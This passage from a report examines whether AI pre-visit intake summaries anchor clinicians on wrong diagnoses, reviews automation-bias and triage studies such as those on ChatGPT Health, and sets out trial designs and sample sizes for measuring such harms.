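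The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in an estimated 55.8% of cases when they could see it and 38.8% when they couldn't. Doctors and the assistant evidently made many of the same mistakes from the same conversation. If every doctor had seen the suggestions, researchers would have attributed all of these mistakes to the assistant. Seeing the suggestion may have caused the remaining 17-point difference, but the interval runs from 3 points lower to 37 points higher, so chance could explain it.

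This experiment is the closest to a consultation with an intake tool, because the doctors had to ask the questions themselves. But the suggestions appeared during the conversation, after the doctor had heard something from the patient. A summary that arrives beforehand might have a stronger effect.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a more direct test. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the physicians who received error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points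 (8.3 to 19.7).

That average includes three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it was about 28 points per flawed case. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the errors could have been larger. But some of the 28 points come from missing out on good advice, and because the trial had no group without AI, it can't separate that loss from the effect of being misled.

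Physicians can abandon a correct diagnosis even after committing to it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI answer with citations and let them revise. In 48 cases the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician switched to a wrong answer. Physicians switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that a citation supported the AI's answer, and in two of the other 25.

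The study doesn't establish that citations make wrong advice dangerous. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations were supportive, and those already persuaded by the AI's answer would be more likely to find its sources convincing. The study compared each physician before and after seeing the advice, without randomising the citations, so it can't show whether the citations persuaded physicians or the physicians were already persuaded.

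Older experiments used images and simpler predictions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute breathing failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist, a news site for hospital doctors, reports 457 participants. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard AI model's predictions and explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Adding explanations didn't reverse that drop.

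*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When a later one was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An intake tool that is usually right would build trust in the same way. But unlike a radiologist reading one image, Joan's doctor can ask her about her ankles.

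In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 medical students, trainees and practising doctors scenarios that included a value from an earlier assessment. Participants anchored on that value, and the effect didn't vary significantly with their level of training.

### Unaided doctors anchor too

Doctors don't necessarily start with an open mind when no AI is involved, and the nurses in the veterans' hospitals weren't using a chatbot. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* analysed 30 emergency cases in which the diagnosis went wrong without any AI involved. The reviewers found anchoring in 16 cases, more than any other bias, and in eight cases the triage label had steered the doctor. They chose failed cases and knew how each one ended, which makes biases easy to find, so the counts are weak evidence of how often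 doctors anchor in ordinary work.

Labels can also carry over between services. *Three Cases of Biliary Disease Presenting With Chest Pain* describes a patient who arrived labelled "suspected ACS", meaning a possible heart attack or a related condition, and later returned by ambulance through a heart-attack network. Heart tests were negative both times, and the cardiac label contributed to the delay in recognising that the problem was in the bile ducts.

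It therefore makes sense to compare the summary's framing with the one the doctor would otherwise have started with. Joan's booking might read "breathless, ?anxiety" because that is what she told the receptionist. A summary that listed her ankles, her ibuprofen and three possible diagnoses, including heart failure, would be a large improvement. Patients in the PreA trial arrived with no referral letter, so their doctors would otherwise have started mostly from the patients' own framing.

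There is reasonable evidence that AI suggestions widen the list of diagnoses a doctor considers. In the Madrid simulation, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations where the doctor could see the assistant's suggestions and 62.3% where the doctor couldn't, although the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in more than a third of cases. AMIE's first-listed diagnosis was wrong about as often in Boston. In Madrid, the gain for the doctor's first choice was smaller and uncertain (9.2 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 20.1), which suggests that the assistant was better at adding possibilities than at settling on one. The doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up, so the gain over normal practice is probably smaller. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

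Cusacovich and colleagues found that doctors gained the most from AI in the hardest cases, at 44 points, and did 8 points worse with it in the easiest. The analysis can't establish that summaries harm simple cases, however. The researchers defined an easy case as one that doctors without AI usually got right, and some cases will have landed in that group because those doctors got lucky. This luck didn't raise the AI group's scores, so that group would look worse even if the assistant made no difference. The same problem inflates the gain in the hardest cases.

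*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that helps show whether reading the AI's view first is harmful. The trial gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases. Some saw the AI's analysis before forming their own, as a doctor with a pre-visit summary would, while others answered first and then saw it. The AI-first group scored 85%. The other group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after, and the difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16).

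This result is weaker evidence for intake tools than it looks, because the AI alone scored higher than the physicians, and a doctor who anchors on advice that good will score well. The trial didn't plant errors, so it didn't test what happens when the first thing the doctor reads is wrong. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, seeing it lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases.

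An average gain can also hide harm to one group of patients. Based on the figures from Jabbour and colleagues, a tool that worked normally for most patients but was biased for the rest would still raise average accuracy as long as the second group made up less than about 28% of patients (4.4 / (4.4 + 11.3)). If a summary tool handled breathless women of Joan's age badly and everyone else well, the clinic's overall figures would look fine.

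### Does showing the evidence against a diagnosis help?

PreA's reports list the evidence against each diagnosis, which could plausibly protect clinicians from anchoring. No trial has shown that this works, because nobody has compared summaries with and without that evidence when the diagnosis is wrong.

Tao and colleagues looked for signs of anchoring in the PreA trial. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes by specialists who had read a PreA report from notes by those who hadn't. It did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.57, P = 0.81), and they found no significant differences in any of five areas, including diagnosis and tests. They call this compelling evidence that doctors didn't simply adopt the AI's content.

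The check would detect doctors copying the report's wording or changing their overall habits. It would probably miss a doctor who wrote "anxiety" for Joan instead of "heart failure", since both are ordinary entries in a specialist's notes. If the result is evidence that PreA didn't harm the specialists' diagnoses, it is also evidence that PreA didn't improve them.

Everett and colleagues came closer to testing the idea with a system that produced a table of possible diagnoses, marked whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed each one, and gave a short critique with the evidence on either side. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, using the same cases and an ordinary version of GPT-4, found no significant improvement in physicians' scores. The critiques may partly explain the better result, but the second system differed in several other ways, and only 8% of its users were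 new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Explanations didn't protect clinicians from the biased model in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, although those explanations were marks on medical images, not written arguments. The dermatology physicians could check sources but still gave up correct answers when the sources seemed to support a wrong one. Written counter-evidence can also be too short to notice. In the *MedRedFlag* review, GPT-5 corrected the patient's false assumption in ten answers that physicians examined, but in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less. A specialist skimming a PreA report could easily miss a correction that short.

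Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. That would remove the most obvious anchor, but also the extra possibilities that seem to help in difficult cases. Neither this approach nor a list of evidence for and against a diagnosis would correct a selective history, because the model can only use what the patient told it. If Joan never mentioned her ankles, they won't appear as evidence against anxiety.

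## How can a trial measure whether clinicians were anchored?

Researchers can measure anchoring by having the tool write a summary for every patient, showing it to the clinician in a random half of visits, and comparing the two groups' diagnoses in the cases where the summary was wrong. Apparently nobody has done this with an intake tool and real patients. Trials usually compare only average accuracy with and without AI, which can hide the harm from anchoring.

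### Why the average can look fine

Suppose the leading diagnosis is wrong in 25% of summaries. Suppose also that clinicians who read the summary gain 4 percentage points of accuracy when the lead is right and lose 10 when it is wrong. If w is the share of wrong leads, G the gain and L the loss, then:

Net change = (1 − w) × G − w × L

Net change = 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 10 = +0.5 points

If good leads from an AI tool added 300 correct diagnoses among 10,000 patients and bad leads prevented 250, the net gain would be half a percentage point. A trial would need about 100,000 patients per group to distinguish that from zero, so the result of almost any real trial would be no detectable difference.

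The net change turns negative when w exceeds G / (G + L), which is 29% here. AMIE's first-listed diagnosis differed from the final one in 44% of the Boston cases. At that rate, the same gain and loss would lower average accuracy by about 2 points. G and L probably won't stay fixed as tools improve, though, because doctors are likely to check a more accurate tool less, which would raise the loss when it is wrong.

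A small Japanese experiment shows the pattern. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians 16 written cases, each with a history that an AI intake tool had taken from a real patient. Half the physicians also saw the tool's list of ten possible diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the right diagnosis in eight and missed it in the other eight.

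| | Physicians with the list | Physicians without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| List contained the right diagnosis | 84% correct | 74% correct | +10 points |
| List missed it | 31% correct | 39% correct | −8 points |
| All cases | 57% correct | 56% correct | +1 point |

(The paper gives 73% for the second figure in the top row, but its totals imply 74%.) Harada and colleagues concluded that the list made no difference to accuracy, which is true of the average. The differences in the first two rows could be chance, since each percentage comes from only 88 answers. But they are in the expected directions, and a larger trial that reported only the bottom row would not show whether they were real.

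### Withholding the summary at random

The Japanese figures also show why a trial needs a group whose clinicians don't see the summary. Physicians with the list did 53 points worse when it was wrong than when it was right, but the list doesn't explain the whole gap. Physicians without the list also did 35 points worse on the cases it got wrong than on those it got right, because cases the software gets wrong tend to be hard for doctors too.

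A withheld summary is one that the tool generates and stores but the clinician never sees. If Joan is in the withheld group, she answers the tool's questions on Wednesday like everybody else, and the summary with anxiety at the top goes into a research file. Her doctor takes the history as usual. Months later, reviewers find that she had heart failure and mark the summary as wrong. They also check the summaries that doctors did read. The tool writes each summary before patients are randomly assigned to a group, so the patients with wrong summaries should be similar in both groups, and any difference in their doctors' accuracy comes from reading the summary.

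*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) classifies a doctor's decision by whether it would match a recommendation if the doctor saw it and if the doctor didn't. An "always aligned" decision matches in both cases, and a "never aligned" decision matches in neither. A "contrarian" decision matches only if the doctor doesn't see the recommendation. A "yielding" decision matches only if the doctor does see it, as when a doctor anchors on a wrong recommendation.

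Nobody can observe yielding in a single visit, because the doctor either saw the summary or didn't. Its share across many visits is simple to estimate if contrarian decisions are rare:

Yielding share = agreement when shown − agreement when withheld

The Madrid simulation had the data to measure anchoring because the software also generated suggestions in the unassisted consultations, where clinicians didn't see them. Cusacovich and colleagues estimated that clinicians agreed with wrong suggestions 38.8% of the time when they hadn't seen them and 55.8% when they had. These rates imply that about 39% of decisions would have matched the wrong suggestion either way, 17% only if the clinician saw it, and 44% in neither case. The 17% is very uncertain because it rests on agreement in 29 of 51 consultations where clinicians saw the suggestion and 19 of 47 where they didn't.

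A withheld-summary trial in a clinic needs some precautions. Joan might not mention her tablets because she assumes her doctor has already read about them. Omissions like this would make the withheld group worse off than patients with no tool at all, so the trial staff should tell every patient that the doctor may not have seen their answers. Any warning sign that needs urgent care must reach the clinic, whichever group the patient is in.

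The tool should keep its diagnoses from the patient too. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a similar design for judges who receive AI recommendations about people under arrest. It assumes that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the judge's decision, and the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge received one. That assumption would fail if the chat told Joan she probably had anxiety, because she could repeat the wrong suggestion to a clinician who hadn't been given the summary. The two groups would then look more alike than they should.

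This design can't measure any benefit patients get from the chat itself, because both groups use it. Measuring the effect of the whole tool requires a third group of patients who don't use it.

### How many patients it takes

Suppose doctors get 80% of the wrong-summary cases right when they don't see the summary, and the trial needs an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. The number of wrong-summary cases in each group is:

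n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

Nobody knows in advance which summaries will be wrong, so the trial has to enrol everyone. If 25% are wrong, it needs 290 / 0.25 = 1,160 patients in each group. The more accurate the tool, the larger the trial:

| Summaries with a wrong lead | Net change in accuracy (gain 4, loss 10) | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.6 points | 2,900 |
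| 25% | +0.5 points | 1,160 |
| 44% | −2.2 points | 660 |

The PreA trial had about 690 patients in each group. If a quarter of the summaries were wrong, a trial of that size could reliably detect a fall of about 13 percentage points, from 80% to 67%.

The starting figure of 80% may be too high, since the Japanese physicians got only 39% of the wrong-list cases right on their own. To detect a fall from 50% to 40%, each group would need about 385 wrong-summary cases and 1,540 patients. Researchers could enroll fewer patients by choosing complaints that the tool often gets wrong, but the result would then apply only to those complaints.

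### Is it the history or the diagnosis?

An AI summary can mislead clinicians through the diagnoses it lists or through the way it presents the patient's history. To separate these effects, a trial needs three groups, in which clinicians see no summary, only the history, or the history with diagnoses. The tool should generate the history and diagnoses for every patient, including those whose clinicians won't see them, so that reviewers can sort the cases in all three groups by whether the tool's diagnosis was right. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the history, and the difference between the last two is the effect of adding diagnoses.

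Three groups of 1,160 patients make 3,480 in total, which may not be enough for the second comparison. If the history alone lowered accuracy in wrong-summary cases from 80% to 75%, and adding the diagnoses lowered it to 70%, detecting the second drop would take about 5,000 patients per group. The second comparison may still be the most useful one for a developer, because leaving out the diagnoses is one of the easiest changes to make to an intake tool.

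The three-group trial by the Cornell and Hong Kong researchers (AEARCTR-0017494) comes closest to this design. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the software drafts text ready for the medical record, and the researchers record whether the physician uses, edits or discards the draft, and how much the physician changes it. They use an expert's diagnosis as the standard. The trial was due to end in April 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

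Recording what happens to the draft is useful, but it measures copying better than anchoring. Joan's doctor could be anchored by the draft yet discard it and type "anxiety" in their own words, or could keep it because it was right. Comparing how often physicians keep wrong drafts and right ones would be more informative, but it would still need a baseline. The registered control patients don't use the tool, so there are no withheld drafts to compare with. The planned size is a bigger obstacle. With about 50 visits per group and a quarter of the drafts wrong, each group would have 12 or 13 informative cases, enough to reliably detect only a drop in accuracy from 80% to about 30% or lower.

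### Who decides what the patient had

The method depends on knowing which summaries were wrong, and a misled doctor can hide an error by writing the summary's diagnosis in the record. This incorporation bias would make the harm look smaller. Suppose a trial has 290 wrong summaries in each group, and doctors who read them diagnose 203 patients correctly (70%), compared with 80% in the withheld group. In 30 of the other 87 cases, the doctor adopts the summary's diagnosis and nothing later corrects the record, so the reviewers count those summaries as right. That leaves 260 summaries counted as wrong, and the doctors' accuracy in those cases appears to be 203 / 260, or 78%. If the withheld group had no such cases, the measured harm would fall from 10 points to 2.

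Reviewers should judge the same share of summaries wrong in both groups, so one check is to compare the two shares. In this example they would be 22.4% and 25%, a gap that could easily be chance. A diagnosis from someone who was not exposed to the summary is better protection.

*Differential Diagnosis Assessment in Ambulatory Care With an Automated Medical History–Taking Device* (Schwitzguebel, Jeckelmann and colleagues, 2019) reports a pilot trial with real patients at a Geneva emergency outpatient unit. The trial randomised 18 junior doctors to work with or without the report from a questionnaire about pain and injuries. A senior physician who never saw the report listed possible diagnoses for each of the 59 patients and decided on the treatment. Both doctors recorded their lists before seeing X-rays or blood results. Junior doctors who read the report listed 75% of the senior physician's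 diagnoses, compared with 59% for those who did not.

This arrangement protected patients as well as the measurement, because no treatment depended on the tool. But a senior doctor's list made before any tests is an imperfect standard, because it is an opinion and can be wrong in hard cases. Schwitzguebel and colleagues found that junior doctors adopted about a fifth of the report's wrong suggestions. Control patients didn't fill in the questionnaire, so nobody can tell how many of those suggestions the doctors would have come up with anyway.

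A second doctor for every patient is too expensive for a trial of 2,320 people, but researchers could arrange one for a random sample and use record review for the rest. They would then know how often the review misses a wrong summary.

Record review works on a large scale. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda in Kenya, where some clinicians had an AI assistant called AI Consult. Independent physicians rated visits for mistakes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the assistant. This average alone can't show whether errors rose in the visits where the AI was wrong. Raters working from records also can't see symptoms that the clinician never asked about.

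### When clinicians get used to the tool

When a trial randomises individual patients, the same doctor sees summaries for some patients and not others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives a biased result if doctors respond differently to a tool as they gain experience with it. They may come to trust it too much, get tired of it and ignore it, or learn when to believe it. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance in their review, only 51 looked at how the effect changed with repeated use.

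In the model of growing trust, the habit of agreeing builds up with exposure. If doctors who read every summary eventually follow a wrong lead 20 percentage points more often than they did at first, doctors in a trial that shows them half the summaries would do so only 10 points more often. The trial would then understate the harm when the summary is wrong by 10 points, compared with a clinic that uses the tool for everyone. The model is for yes-or-no decisions with a fixed recommendation, so the figure is only a rough guide for a written summary.

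Their remedy is a trial in which some doctors always see the AI's recommendation, some never do, some start partway through and some stop partway through. The doctors who start partway through show the initial effect of seeing it. Comparing them with doctors who have seen it all along shows how much habit adds to that effect, and the doctors who stop show whether their own skills have declined.

This design needs many doctors. In the simulations of growing trust, when habit added 20 points, it estimated the average effect more accurately than randomising case by case only with more than about 175 doctors. When habit added 10 points, it needed more than about 830. The PreA trial had 111 specialists.

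Randomising patients is the practical choice for most trials of intake tools, with a separate analysis of each doctor's first and last weeks. If the gap between patients whose summaries were shown and those whose summaries were withheld widens over that time in wrong-summary cases, doctors are probably coming to rely on the tool. A large hospital network could randomise doctors instead. This requires more patients because patients who share a doctor tend to have similar results, but the increase is smaller here than in an ordinary trial because only the wrong-summary cases count. A doctor with 20 patients has about five such cases, so at a correlation of 0.05 the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2. The trial would need about 1,390 patients and 70 doctors per group.

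### Why PreA's comparison of notes is weak evidence

The program that Tao and colleagues trained to recognise notes by specialists who had read a PreA report achieved an F1 score of only 0.57. It learned from two thirds of 876 notes, 576 of them from visits with a report, and the researchers tested it on the rest. The F1 score combines precision, the share of notes labelled "PreA" that really were, with recall, the share of PreA notes that the program found. A coin toss would have a precision of 0.66, because 66% of the notes came from PreA visits, and a recall of 0.50:

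F1 = 2 × 0.66 × 0.50 / (0.66 + 0.50) ≈ 0.57

So the program did no better than chance, if PreA notes were the class it was scored on. That is little reassurance, because anchoring would change only a few notes. If a quarter of the reports were wrong and diagnostic accuracy fell by 10 percentage points in those cases, reading the reports would have changed the diagnosis in 2.5% of visits. That is about 14 of the 576 notes, and only about five of the notes used to test the program.

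The researchers' other comparisons would miss these few notes too. They compared the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments each note listed, so a note that lists only "anxiety" would have the same diagnosis count as one that lists only "heart failure". Showing the reports only on the patient's phone also eliminated copied text, the most detectable sign of influence, but specialists could still adopt a report's idea.

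The trial would have produced much better evidence if control patients had also used PreA while they waited, which would have taken about three and a half minutes each, and their reports had been stored but not shown to the specialists. The researchers could then have compared the 66.7% agreement on diagnosis between reports and notes with the agreement when specialists had not seen the reports. The difference would have estimated the reports' influence. Basu asks for a safety outcome, fixed in advance, that counts how often PreA left out an important finding, included an unsupported one or anchored the physician. Stored reports would make it possible to count cases of anchoring.

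### Planting errors on purpose

Waiting for a tool to make mistakes is slow, and researchers can't deliberately give a doctor a false summary of a real patient. They can do so with actors or written cases, where nobody is ill. Two doctors then see the same Joan, played by the same actor, and only the first line of the summary differs. (An actor can't fake swollen ankles, so the case should turn on something the doctor has to ask about, such as the ibuprofen.)

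Most of the summaries still have to be right, or doctors will stop believing them. In the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 12 of the 40 suggestions that followed the trust-building ones were wrong. If each doctor saw 16 patients, four of them with a false lead, about 73 doctors in each group would provide the 290 informative cases, not allowing for similarities between cases seen by the same doctor. Software can also play the patient. The Madrid researchers used a voice model for this, and they later checked the transcripts and found that it had strayed from its role in 16 of 260 consultations.

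Invented errors may not resemble the ones a tool makes, and they might be too obvious or too subtle to show whether clinicians were anchored. Researchers can avoid this by collecting real mistakes, as Harada's team did by choosing cases in which the intake tool's list had missed the diagnosis. Such mistakes should be easy to find. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* examined AI Monshin, an intake tool used by more than 1,400 Japanese medical facilities, and found the correct diagnosis in only half of its ten-item lists. These patients had been hospitalized unexpectedly, so they were probably harder to diagnose than most. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* used histories from the same tool to build 20 written cases.

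Clinicians can question an actor but not a written case. The physicians in Harada's study had two minutes to read each history and couldn't ask the patient about anything it left out. This probably makes a wrong lead look more harmful than it would be in a consultation.

### Asking for the diagnosis twice

Researchers can also record the clinician's diagnosis before and after reading the AI's output. This shows when individual clinicians change their minds, including the worst changes, from right to wrong. But on its own, this method can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again with AI help on the same day. Some would have improved on a second reading anyway, and a control group that reviewed its answers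 without AI would show how many.

For an intake tool, it is also a problem if doctors examine the patient and record a diagnosis before opening the summary, because the summary is meant to be read before the visit. Committing to a diagnosis first may protect doctors from the anchoring that the trial is meant to measure.

A trial can measure anchoring by asking doctors for a diagnosis before and after the consultation. Before seeing the patient, each doctor reads either the AI summary or only the booking note, then records the most likely diagnosis and how sure they are, as a percentage. They do the same after the patient leaves. Suppose the summary wrongly suggests anxiety. If doctors who read it start at 70% for anxiety and end at 65%, while those who read only the booking note start at 40% and end at 15%, the consultation is failing to correct the summary's error. Recording a diagnosis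 may itself make doctors think harder or commit to their first answer, so only a randomly chosen half of them should have to do it.

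## Which other harms should be counted, and who bears them?

A pre-visit tool can harm a patient even if it doesn't mislead the doctor. For example, Joan might get much worse on Wednesday night while a chatbot helps her draft questions. Researchers have hardly begun to count such events. Neither the PreA trial by Tao and colleagues nor the trials of question lists in the Cochrane review reported a count.

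Before a trial starts, researchers need to decide exactly what event counts as a harm, which patients it could happen to, and who judges whether it happened. Anchoring needs its own trial design, but these definitions would work for the other main harms:

| Harm | Event | Out of | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency missed or delayed | A patient who needed same-day care got it later | Everyone randomised, and separately everyone who needed same-day care | Two clinicians who don't know the group, from later records |
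| Appointment cancelled after reassurance | A patient cancelled or missed a visit they needed because the chat had reassured them | Everyone with an appointment | The patient for the reason, a clinician for the need |
| Invented or omitted history | The summary has a fact the patient never gave, or lacks an important one | All summaries, read or unread | A clinician with the transcript, plus a pharmacist's interview for a sample |
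| New anxiety | The state anxiety score rose by ten points or more and was still up the next day | Everyone who filled in the scale before the chat | The patient |
| Private concern left out | A patient kept a worry from the tool and never raised it at the visit | Everyone interviewed afterwards | The patient, alone with the interviewer |
| Patient's agenda displaced | A concern listed beforehand went unaddressed while the visit covered a topic the tool had introduced | Patients who listed a concern | A rater with the recording |
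| Disclosure of health data | Somebody the patient hadn't agreed to saw what they typed | Everyone who typed anything | An auditor independent of the developer |

The choice of denominator matters most for emergencies. Suppose 10,000 patients use a tool, 20 of them need same-day care, and five of those 20 get it too late. That is 0.05% of users but 25% of those who needed same-day care. A trial should report both rates, and the same rates for the control group, because people also put off urgent care when they don't use the tool.

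To count harm from cancelled appointments, evaluators need to check attendance records and phone the patients. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found that evidence on whether people follow chatbots' advice about symptoms rests largely on what they intend to do. In the AMIE study, Brodeur and colleagues checked what happened, and found that two of the 100 patients who finished a chat missed their appointment. One was outside Massachusetts when her remote visit was due, which state law doesn't allow, and the other's symptoms had gone. Their charts showed that both saw their doctor later and came to no harm.

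Ten points on the anxiety scale is about one standard deviation in the older trials. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that ordinary web searches can worsen health anxiety by giving prominence to severe or unlikely conditions, and a chatbot's list of possible causes could do the same. But some new anxiety is justified. A patient who learns that breathlessness with swollen ankles can mean heart failure has reason to worry, and the worry may bring her to the clinic. A clinician should therefore judge afterwards whether each rise in anxiety was out of proportion to the illness.

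Private concerns are probably more common than the trials suggest, because the trials excluded many of the people who have them. In Boston, two of the 114 patients who began a chat wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their booking. One concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, so both patients had to leave the study. Tan and colleagues removed 53 conversations from people who had confirmed they were eligible for Google's trial but were not, for example because they described symptoms of an excluded condition. When relatives answer for the patient, as some did in the PreA trial, the patient has little chance to raise a worry they haven't told the family about.

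Data handling in a study can be much stricter than in everyday use. The Boston hospital kept the AMIE transcripts in its own storage, and staff removed identifying details by hand and checked the result before Google received anything. Joan doesn't have these protections if she types her history into her own chatbot account.

### Do people judge urgency better with a chatbot?

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios describing an illness at home. Participants chose among five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that explained their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomised participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o,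 Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

When they received the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

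The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they were given the full scenario, partly because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the story. Second, people often missed the right suggestion, and named a relevant condition in under 35% of conversations. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only a third were right. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

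The main objection to the study is that participants were paid £2.25 to play a part. Joan can feel her own ankles, so she could answer a follow-up question that the scenario card doesn't cover. She may also take more care over her own health than a volunteer takes over a stranger's. The models are also old, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users would do better. They also tried replacing the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

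Newer models still often skip the questions that would bring out missing facts. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that reveal the patient's story in stages. When the right next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of answers did so, even though the models were told to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. Other answers combined several kinds of advice. When asked about dizziness, ChatGPT-5.5 gave self-care tips, a long list of reasons to call an ambulance and, at the very end, the questions it needed answered. Raters who count missed emergencies should therefore judge what a worried reader would do after such a reply, not only whether the correct advice appears somewhere in it.

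*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* concludes from this experiment and the ChatGPT Health test that patients should not use public language models for advice on diagnosis or urgency. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion for urgency, because people without a model chose the right action just as rarely. The models didn't help, but they didn't measurably make things worse. The evidence against using them for diagnosis is stronger, since people with a model did worse than those without.

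### The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health tool within four days of its launch in January 2026. The Mount Sinai team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, with and without test results or vital signs. They ran each of the 60 cases in 16 variants that changed the patient's race and sex, whether friends had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. In each of the 960 runs, the tool had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

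The tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of the 64 answers to clear emergencies (52%). It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of answers to cases that needed only rest at home, but never recommended the emergency department for those cases.

The 64 answers came from only four of the 60 cases and covered two illnesses. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, accounted for the rest. In a supplementary test on stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the main artery, the tool missed none in 128 answers. Pooling both sets gives 33 misses in 192, or about one in six, so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers picked. A reviewer also pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that 960 answers aren't 960 separate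 tests if changing the patient's race or sex hardly changes the answer.

OpenAI objected to the format. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that health conversations in ChatGPT don't typically unfold this way, and the company told Medical Economics that the tool is built for exchanges in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that ordinary users, who give less complete information, are unlikely to get better advice. Results from Bean's experiment support that reply, but forcing a model to answer with one letter could still distort its advice.

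Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested this by running the same 60 cases through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording and the form of the answer separately. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough was:

| | Answer as one of four letters | Answer in free text |
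|---|---|---|
| Original clinical wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | 21% | 50% |

With the original format, the newer models missed 17% of emergencies, all on the asthma case without test results. The miss rate was highest when the models answered patients' wording in free text, the condition closest to real use. But every miss there was advice to see a doctor within a day or two, and the typical answer was to be seen the same day. For the diabetic patient, the models usually advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once and going to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. The clinician who audited a sample of answers rated this advice as safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department.

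After the retest, 52% can't be used as the general rate at which AI tools miss emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access ChatGPT Health, so the retest doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. A conditional plan also protects only the patients who carry it out, and Bean's participants often failed to use correct advice they had been given. A trial that follows patients avoids the dispute over lettered answers because it counts how many got to hospital in time.

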